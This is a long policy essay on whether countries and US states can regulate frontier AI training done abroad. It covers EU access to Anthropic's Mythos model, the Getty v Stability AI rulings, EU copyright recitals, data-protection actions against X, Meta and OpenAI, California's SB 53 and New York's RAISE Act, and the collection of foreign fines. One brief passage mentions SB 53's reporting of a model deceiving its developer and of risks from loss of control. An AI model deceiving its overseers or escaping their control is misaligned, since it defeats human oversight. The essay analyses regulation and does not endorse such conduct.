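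PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that in April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic had signed, covers risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". Despite Anthropic's signature, EU officials still had no access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model.

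In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing.

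Then, in June, the US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers kept the preview, but ENISA was cut off.

ENISA got Mythos 5 to test in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). That was about five months after Anthropic announced the preview. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed, but ENISA could not use it, Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports.

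Regnier credited "constructive engagement" for the access, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The AI Office could have ordered access by then, but it is unclear whether an order would have worked. The Office can evaluate only models that the Act covers, and Anthropic could have argued that the Act didn't cover a model it had offered only to a few approved partners, especially if none of them was in the EU.

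The access also came too late to prevent harm. Mythos 5 was one of the three models in Anthropic's July disclosure, so it had entered an outside organisation's systems before ENISA began testing it. The tests concern how well the model finds security flaws, not how Anthropic trained it.

EU officials at least knew which model to ask for, because Anthropic had announced it. A developer does not have to announce a model it uses only internally. The code of practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to report on the models they sell in the EU. Pistillo notes that these reports must outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. The AI Office could learn from these reports that a stronger internal model exists, but it would gain no clear right to test it.

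The EU could close more of the gap by amending the Act. Apollo Research points out that California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. If the EU copied that wording, it would still need a connection to a model that never leaves California. The obvious one is the developer's other business in Europe. The EU could require any developer that sells a frontier model there to follow safety rules for all its frontier models, including those it keeps for itself. A developer could then avoid the rules only by leaving the EU market.

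## What happened when courts and regulators faced training done abroad?

No court has yet decided whether a country's AI safety rules cover a training run abroad. But photo agencies, publishers and privacy regulators have tried to use local law against foreign runs because developers had copied pictures, articles and posts. Although they objected to the training data and C is concerned with what the models can do, C's testing law would still face many of the same obstacles.

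### Getty's missing evidence

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that turns text into pictures. According to the law firm CMS's case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Getty alleged that Stability had trained the first version on 12 million photos, videos and illustrations from Getty's websites, including 7.3 million copyright works. Stability had its headquarters in London but said it had done the training in the United States, on computers rented from Amazon.

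Each country's copyright law covers only copying done within its borders, so Getty had to prove that at least part of the training took place in the UK. Stability tried to end the case early on the ground that none of it had. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, refused because Stability's internal documents might still reveal some work in the UK.

Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* notes that by the trial in June 2025, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK. Getty dropped its claim about the training in its closing arguments, along with a related claim about its database. The judge later dismissed both because Getty had "fought to closing submissions and then abandoned" them. Her order also stated that the court had not decided whether the training would have been an infringement, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary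 copyright infringement findings*.

The UK was in a better position than C because it was both the home state and a market state, and its court clearly had jurisdiction over a London company. The court still had no rule to apply to the training run, because the statute covers anyone's copying in the UK but not a British company's copying abroad.

### Importing the weights

Getty's second argument relied on Britain's ban on importing infringing copies. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Parliament wrote this rule with goods like pirated books in mind.

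Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article. It claimed that making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). It also argued that the weights were imported when users in the UK downloaded them, and it objected to distribution through the Hugging Face platform (Slaughter and May, 2025, *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*).

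The judge ruled on 4 November 2025. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that she accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so weights can qualify. Getty had argued that the statute did not require the article to be a copy, as long as making it in Britain would have been unlawful. The judge disagreed and held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. Training had adjusted the weights in response to Getty's photos, but the finished model did not store the photos.

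Getty's reading would make anyone who brings a model into the UK answerable for how the developer made it. Under the judge's reading, a developer can copy millions of pictures in a country that allows it and then bring the resulting model, which doesn't contain the pictures, into the UK.

A week later, a Munich court reached a different result in a case about OpenAI's models. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that the memorised text inside a model was itself a copy. The law was different, and so were the facts, because simple prompts had made ChatGPT repeat the lyrics almost word for word. A model that retains protected works may therefore break copyright law where it is sold, even if the developer trained it elsewhere.

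Getty did win a small part of its case. The judge found limited trade mark infringement in some pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion, which carried imitations of the Getty or iStock watermark. The place of training made no difference to this claim because it was about pictures that users in the UK could generate.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, which was due in November 2026. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. Even a complete victory for Getty would leave a large gap, because a customer who downloads weights arguably imports them, but one who sends questions to a server in B imports only the answers. Stability's training did not change. The court ordered no retraining, and Stability had already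 moved on to newer versions.

Getty also has a case in California, where American law applies to the copying. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes how American judges have split on whether training is "fair use", which needs no permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models.

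### Recital 106

EU lawmakers anticipated that AI providers might train models abroad. EU copyright law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns) unless the owner has opted out. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. Under Recital 106, providers should meet this requirement wherever the training takes place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU market by using lower standards elsewhere.

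Alexander Peukert, a German copyright scholar, distinguishes a minimalist reading from a maximalist one. Suppose a developer in Texas copies French newspapers that have opted out, trains a model there and then sells it in Paris. On the minimalist reading, only American law covers the copying, and the later sale involves no further copying for training. On the maximalist reading, the developer must respect the French opt-outs because it sells the model in the EU. Peukert prefers a compromise that depends on whether the developer collected the articles from servers in the EU.

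João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, is close to the minimalist side. In Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, he argues that a recital can only explain a duty, not create one, and that this recital tries to extend the article it is supposed to explain. He also thinks it odd to punish a provider for breaching EU copyright law if it obeyed the copyright law that applied. He would apply EU law to scraping with a clear link to EU territory, but considers this an ordinary territorial rule.

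Server location is an awkward basis for deciding which country's law applies to training. A Hungarian newspaper may rent its server in Virginia, and large websites keep copies of their pages in many countries. The developer's legal duties could then depend on which machine answered its request for a page.

The maximalists have a good reply to the complaint about oddness. A Japanese factory breaks no European law by making weak brakes, but it still cannot sell them in Europe. The lawyer Giuseppe Abbamonte, whom Quintais cites, calls the copyright duty a "market entry requirement". The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* also rejects the view that the article is extraterritorial. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati argues that the copying may fall under EU law because it is an essential step towards a model that people use in the EU.

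But the brakes example works only if the law clearly sets a standard for brakes. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and if that law does not cover copying in Texas, a developer may have nothing to comply with there. The minimalists have the better reading of the current text. Lawmakers could fix this by moving the recital's rule into the article itself.

They would also have to decide what to do about suppliers of training data. Developers often train on data gathered by others, such as the non-profits Common Crawl and LAION. The AI Act's copyright duties do not apply to these collectors, and Quintais doubts that a developer can honour opt-outs that its supplier lawfully ignored. For now the EU relies partly on the voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to respect opt-outs. Elon Musk's xAI signed the code's safety chapter in 2025 but refused to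 sign the copyright chapter, which it called an overreach.

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted, by a large majority, a resolution asking for EU copyright law to apply to every generative AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it, and for a ban on models that do not comply. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the law. In January 2025, Britain's House of Lords voted for a similar rule about foreign training, but the House of Commons removed it.

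A market ban would give the maximalist reading a clear legal basis. It would also be a severe penalty for a wrong that a developer often cannot undo, because removing one newspaper's articles from a finished model usually requires retraining it.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU's highest court may soon rule on AI training for the first time, though perhaps without saying much about where it happens. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Its main example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini summarised the plan and invented a pool for the dolphins, with exact dimensions (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). In April 2025, a Budapest court sent the EU court four questions, two of them about training.

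In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they refuse to answer the training questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training was not an "online use" of the articles, which is what the publishers' right covers.

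If the judges follow Advocate General Szpunar's main advice, they will not rule on training. In case they disagree with that advice, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also discusses training and concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it. Part of the opinion concerns training outside the EU, but Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the judges adopt his view that training is generally lawful, developers will gain less by training abroad, mostly the freedom to ignore opt-outs.

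The opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged them in May to be cautious (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, 2026; Peukert was a co-author).

Getty could not show where Stability had trained its model, and Like Company could not show what Google had trained on. Developers hold the evidence on both points. Kochetkov notes that copyright owners cannot independently inspect training data, so the summary that the AI Act requires providers to publish is their only routine source. Someone trying to prove that a developer skipped a safety test would have even less evidence than a photographer, who can at least look for a watermark in the model's output.

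### X, Meta and the Irish regulator

Data protection regulators have had more success, mainly because they could stop the data before it left Europe. X, formerly Twitter, serves its European users through a company in Dublin. On 7 May 2024 it began using their public posts to train Grok, the model its sister company xAI was building in the United States. In August the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop this. It was the first time the Commission had used that power.

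Within days, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the promise permanent, which ended the case. xAI lost some of its training data, but as far as is known, the promise did not require it to retrain or withdraw any model already trained on the posts. xAI released Grok-2 in the same month as the court action. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether the training had been lawful.

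Meta planned to start training on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June 2024. After noyb complained in eleven countries, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta announced a pause on 14 June. During the pause, which lasted almost a year, Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, presumably without training them on those posts.

Meta began training on European users' public posts on 27 May 2025. A few days earlier, a court in Cologne had refused a German consumer group's request to stop the plan. By the time training began, Meta had given users more notice and an easier form for objecting, and it left out private messages and the accounts of minors. The Irish regulator had therefore delayed the use of the data and secured better conditions for it. But it had no say in how Meta tested its models, and Meta kept building them during the pause.

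The Irish regulator also asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, what should happen to a model trained unlawfully. The Board answered in December 2024 that regulators may in some cases order the developer to delete the model. But if nobody can extract personal data from the finished model, its later use may fall outside data protection law. The Board's answer, like the British judge's decision in Getty's case, depended largely on what remains in the weights.

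These powers may weaken. As part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission has proposed a clause confirming that AI training can count as a "legitimate interest", which would allow it without users' consent. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) still described the package as a proposal in November.

### Italy's fine on OpenAI

OpenAI had no European office when the Italian regulator ordered it in March 2023 to stop handling Italians' data. It took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with clearer notices, an age check, a setting that let users keep their chats out of training, and a form for people who objected to the use of their data. These changes may have removed some data from later training runs, but they could not affect GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in 2022.

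In December 2024 Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because the company had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The order that threatened OpenAI's service there had more effect in a month than the fine had in more than a year.

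OpenAI has since opened an office in Dublin, which made the Irish regulator its main supervisor in the EU. Before that, each national regulator could act against it separately. A developer without a European office is harder to collect money from, but it may have to deal with more than twenty regulators at once.

### Tying a safety rule to the sale

C could model its testing law on the copyright rule that Getty first relied on, and forbid anyone to train a powerful model without tests. Such a law suits B, where the training happens. For C it would probably fail, as Getty's claim did, even if C could show exactly where the training took place. C could state that the law applies abroad, but would then need the effects doctrine or another ground to defend applying it there.

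Laws tied to data have worked faster than any others, but only where a company within the state's reach held the data. Ireland could put pressure on X because X's Dublin company was responsible for the posts. It would have been much harder to stop a developer that had copied the same posts from the open web, as Clearview did with photos. Even where C can withhold data, it can't use that power to add a safety test to a training run. A developer that loses C's data will probably train without it, and the model may be just as dangerous.

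C should therefore tie its rule to the finished product, as a market-access condition does. C's own testers can check what a released model can do, but by then it is too late to address dangers that arise during training. C also cannot tell from the weights whether the developer ran a test halfway through training, because a skipped test leaves nothing in them comparable to a copied song lyric.

The condition therefore has to cover the training itself, and the British import rule is a good starting point. C could forbid anyone to offer a model in C if its training would have broken C's safety rules had it taken place there. To avoid the problems that Getty and the EU ran into, the law should:

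- apply to remote access as well as downloads
- state the rule about foreign training in a binding article, since a recital is too weak
- make the seller responsible for the whole run, including any part that a supplier carried out
- require the seller to prove that the tests took place

The last of these matters most. Getty could not prove its case about the training even with the help of a court, access to Stability's documents and a chance to question its witnesses. C's regulator would start with less. If the seller has the burden of proof, missing records count against the developer, much as a refused inspection counts against a foreign drug maker. A dishonest developer could still invent records, so C would need heavy penalties for false ones and some way to check records against the unfinished copies of the model.

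## Can California or New York regulate training done elsewhere?

California, like a foreign country, has no power to send inspectors into a data centre in Texas. The US Constitution also limits how far a state may burden trade with other states, and Congress can override state laws. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models despite these limits. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has too.

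### Who has to obey

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its text does not require the developer, the training or the customers to have any link to California. Read literally, it would require a large company in Beijing to publish a safety plan even if it trained such a model in Inner Mongolia and had no American customers.

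New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It applies to a model offered in New York no matter where the developer trained it. It arguably also covers a model that a few engineers in a Manhattan office helped to build. It does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas, although SB 53's wording would.

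Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated rewrite in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer has had to comply with it yet.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
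| Heaviest duties | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Required link to the state | None in the text | Developed, deployed or operating there, at least in part |
| Due by release | Published safety plan and transparency report | The same in outline |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

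SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, but it does not require any particular test, during training or afterwards. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The plan must explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases the model.

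The law also covers companies' internal use of their models, where the EU AI Act's coverage is uncertain. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state therefore learns about risks from models that nobody outside the company can use, but only those risks the company has chosen to assess. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's purpose as gathering evidence for later laws. On that view, starting with disclosure makes sense, although a developer could comply by writing a weak plan and following it.

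### Beer prices and pig pens

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts infer that states may not obstruct this trade even when Congress has not acted, a limit lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law usually fails if it discriminates against businesses from other states. A law that treats everyone alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if the burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds the local benefits.

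*Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989) seemed to add a third rule. People in Connecticut were driving to neighbouring states for cheaper beer, so Connecticut required brewers to affirm that their prices there were no higher than their lowest prices in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. A brewer that had posted its Connecticut price for the month could not offer a discount in Boston. The US Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that a state may not control trade wholly outside its borders, even if that trade affects the state. Taken literally, this would rule out most state laws about training elsewhere.

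The Court read *Healy* much more narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to rebuild their pens were in places like Iowa. They argued that California was controlling how people farmed elsewhere.

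No justice accepted that this alone made the law invalid. The Court read *Healy* as a case about protectionism, because Connecticut had tried to deprive its neighbours of lower prices. California's law treated Californian and Iowan farmers alike and applied only to meat sold in California.

The farmers also lost on the balancing test, by five votes to four. Some justices in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh money against animal welfare, and others thought the farmers had not alleged a serious enough burden on trade. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett voted with the majority but agreed with the dissenters that the alleged burden was substantial. An AI developer could therefore still challenge a costly state law under the balancing test.

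The ruling also left open how far a state may regulate conduct that happens entirely outside its borders. The American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from a group that lobbies for start-ups, stresses the Court's suggestion that such regulation might violate the Constitution's structure. Such regulation is most doubtful when the conduct neither causes nor is meant to cause harm in the regulating state. The Court's wording closely follows the 1911 ruling behind the effects doctrine, so an American state faces much the same question as C.

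### Selling a model and training one

Suppose California banned the sale of any frontier model to Californians unless independent testers had examined it during training. This law would resemble the pork rule. A developer in Texas could ignore it by giving up its Californian customers, and a developer in San Francisco would have to meet the same standard.

Suppose the law instead barred anyone from training a frontier model without such tests. If California applied it to a Texas company that did no business in California, the state would be regulating conduct wholly outside its borders. It would have to argue that the untested model threatened people in California, and would face the same difficulties as with any risky training run that has not yet harmed anyone.

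SB 53 is open to this objection because several of its duties depend on a company having trained a model, and even its release report is required no matter where the release takes place. A judge could avoid the problem by applying the law only to companies that work or sell in California. California courts already presume that state laws do not cover conduct elsewhere unless the legislature clearly intended them to. New York's lawmakers wrote such a limit into the RAISE Act, which MultiState thinks could help the law survive a challenge. That limit leaves a gap for models used only in other states.

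Critics respond that training AI models differs from producing pork. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that a farmer can build separate pens for pigs whose meat will be sold in California, while a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each state. On this view, the cost that helps one state's training rules spread through the Brussels effect also gives a court a reason to strike them down.

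This is a good objection, but the farmers made a similar one and lost. They said that because packers cut up each pig and send the pieces to many states, they would in practice have to raise far more pigs to California's standard than Californians eat. The objection also assumes that the states' rules conflict. Fifty different sets of tests would be expensive, but, as with rules from two countries, a developer would need a second model only if one state prohibited something that another required.

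The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* defends state AI laws. In 1997 a federal court struck down a New York law on indecent material online because publishers could not tell which visitors were in New York. Companies can now locate their users and adjust a service state by state. The essay notes that the Supreme Court relied on such changes in technology in 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. It finds little evidence that existing state AI laws burden trade excessively.

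That argument works well for a rule about what a chatbot may show a teenager, but less well for a rule about training, which a developer cannot adjust state by state. It still helps defend a condition on sales, because a developer that objects to California's rules can block Californians.

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the investment firm a16z make the opposite case. Their paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that many state proposals impose costs in other states that far outweigh the local benefits. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* proposes letting states punish harmful uses, such as fraud, while leaving rules about how companies build models to Congress. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in fewer rules. The proposed split between states and Congress is also hard to reconcile with the pork case, in which California successfully defended a law regulating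 how farmers made a product.

SB 53 should be fairly safe from a challenge over compliance costs, because it mostly requires documents and its heavier duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. A law that delayed every frontier training run by a month would impose a much larger burden. California could also point to larger benefits than it could for its pork law, since it would be protecting its own hospitals and residents, whereas most of the pigs lived in other states. But the state would have to show that the tests reduced the danger.

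### Training in another country

If the data centre is in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, California also has to avoid interfering with American foreign policy. In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs find unpaid claims. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4 because it interfered with the President's agreements with Germany, Austria and France to settle such claims by other means.

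Like SB 53, the insurance law in *Garamendi* required disclosure about conduct abroad. No comparable agreement on AI training limits California today. If the federal government promised the United Arab Emirates or China that it would handle safety checks on training through its own channels, developers could cite *Garamendi* to challenge a state that demanded more.

### The federal challenge

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the order favoured a "minimally burdensome" federal approach and called on the Justice Department to challenge state laws that conflict with it. The order also encouraged agencies to look for ways to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" rules. In January 2026 the department announced an AI Litigation Task Force to bring the cases.

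As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, the President cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and since the pork case the constitutional argument has been weaker than the order implies. The threat to withhold federal funds may worry states more, but Congress has to authorise any conditions on those funds.

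Congress could settle the matter by overriding state laws (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt to block state rules, in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They argued that states must be free to protect residents, especially children.

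A bipartisan draft released in the House in June 2026 dealt more directly with training. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Such a law would probably suspend much of SB 53, which already gives way to federal law where the two conflict. But in September the United States still had no comprehensive AI law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

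A decent democratic argument for federal rules is that Texans live with the effects of California's training rules but cannot vote there. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed an earlier state bill, also thinks the federal government should regulate AI safety. But a ban on state laws without a working federal replacement would leave Texans and Californians with no rules. The House draft did offer a replacement, though its value would depend on how well federal officials enforced it.

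### Enforcement in California

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. A watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). In September, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

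The Hugging Face break-in was a more serious test. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. SB 53 requires reports of deaths or injuries after a loss of control, of harm from a catastrophic risk, and of some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. A break-in that injured nobody can easily fall outside all of these categories. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

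The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let outside researchers investigate. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the researchers to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the incident. OpenAI had opposed both bills, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

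California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI deceived the public and that its practices are a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community, but mentions no claim under SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

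The lawsuit concerns how OpenAI developed and tested its models, which is what C wants to regulate. If Bonta wins, a court could order changes to those practices, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer subject to the law's heavier duties.

SB 53's own effects are harder to identify. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the law as making existing voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mandatory, so these companies might have published much of the same material anyway. But before 2026 they could drop those commitments without breaking any law.

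California has had an advantage that C lacks, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Bonta could serve papers on OpenAI in San Francisco and sue in a court that almost certainly has jurisdiction over it. California is therefore in A's position for most American frontier models, and we can learn little from its record about enforcement against developers based elsewhere. A Chinese developer whose open weights Californians download would be a better test. Bonta might win a judgment against such a company, but he would then have to find assets that an American court could reach.

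## Do fines and prosecutions work against companies with no local office?

A regulator that wins its case still has to collect the fine. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers websites with users in the UK wherever the company is based. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that if a company has British assets, a court can confirm the debt and bailiffs can seize and sell those assets. If it has none, Ofcom has to look for people and property abroad, often with help from foreign police or private specialists. It then depends on a foreign court to recognise the British judgment.

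### Why foreign courts refuse

Courts in A will usually refuse to collect C's fine, though it remains a valid debt in C. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1825, and courts in Britain and many other countries follow the same rule.

The rule covers penalties owed to a state, but not compensation owed to a victim. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), a company director had signed a false statement about the company's capital, which made him personally liable for its debts under New York law. A Maryland court considered this a penalty and refused to help a creditor collect. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the law was meant to compensate the injured creditor rather than punish an offence against the public.

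A fine for skipping a safety test is a penalty under that standard. C could instead give victims a right to sue the developer, since American courts often enforce foreign judgments for compensation if the foreign court had jurisdiction and its procedure was fair. But victims can sue only after a model has hurt them, and C wants developers to run safety tests before anyone is hurt.

Judges have a decent reason for the rule, because collecting foreign fines would require them to decide which countries' criminal laws deserved their help. Governments can agree to make exceptions, and EU members have agreed to collect many of one another's fines. C has no such agreement with the United States or China covering AI safety.

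C is left with the assets it can find on its own territory, which may include money that companies there owe the developer. A developer with no office in C may still have large business customers there, and C's courts could probably order them to pay the regulator what they owe the developer.

### Local representatives

The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act require local representatives, who are meant to help with this problem. Officials can at least serve papers on them, which might have spared Greece the trouble it had delivering the Clearview decision.

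The representative is often a law firm or an agency that represents many clients and holds none of the developer's money. It may also be hard to punish. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), the English High Court held that a representative under the GDPR is not liable for breaches by the foreign company it represents. The EU's Digital Services Act, however, allows authorities to hold representatives liable. An agency that accepts this risk will presumably ask its client for money in advance, which would at least bring some of the client's money into the EU.

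A bigger weakness is that a company willing to ignore the main law can also ignore the duty to appoint a local representative. In 2021 the Dutch data protection regulator announced a €525,000 fine against LocateFamily.com, a foreign website that published people's addresses, for having no representative in the EU. The regulator then had to collect the fine without a local representative, which is the problem the duty is meant to prevent. Germany fined the messaging service Telegram about €5.1 million in 2022, partly because Telegram had named nobody in Germany to receive official papers.

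A state has much more power over a company with local employees, and it can abuse that power. In September 2021 Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after officials reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in Russia. C could collect fines without threatening employees by requiring a deposit or bank guarantee, as American customs does with importers, and taking any fine out of it. But a developer that doesn't want to sell in C would have no reason to provide either.

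### Ofcom and 4chan

4chan is an American message board where people post anonymously. It says it has no assets in Britain, so its dispute with Ofcom is a good test of what a fine can do by itself. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its written assessment of the risk that users would see illegal content. 4chan did not reply. The penalties that followed are set out in Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025):

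| Date | Breach | Fine | Further daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ignored two requests for information | £20,000 | £100 for up to 60 days |
| March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500 until 1 June at the latest |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 until 1 June at the latest |
| March 2026 | Terms of service did not explain how it protects users | £20,000 | £100 until 1 June at the latest |

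The fixed fines total £540,000, and the daily penalties could have added £54,000. 4chan has refused to pay. When Ofcom sent payment details again in July 2026, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights, including free speech. They also said that Ofcom's orders had no legal effect in America because it had sent them by email instead of using the US-UK treaty on legal assistance (Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*).

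Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' lawsuit against Ofcom, the UK regulator, on 15 September 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). Foreign governments and their agencies are normally immune from lawsuits in American courts. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but the judge held that it didn't apply because Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses don't ordinarily do. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the right to free speech.

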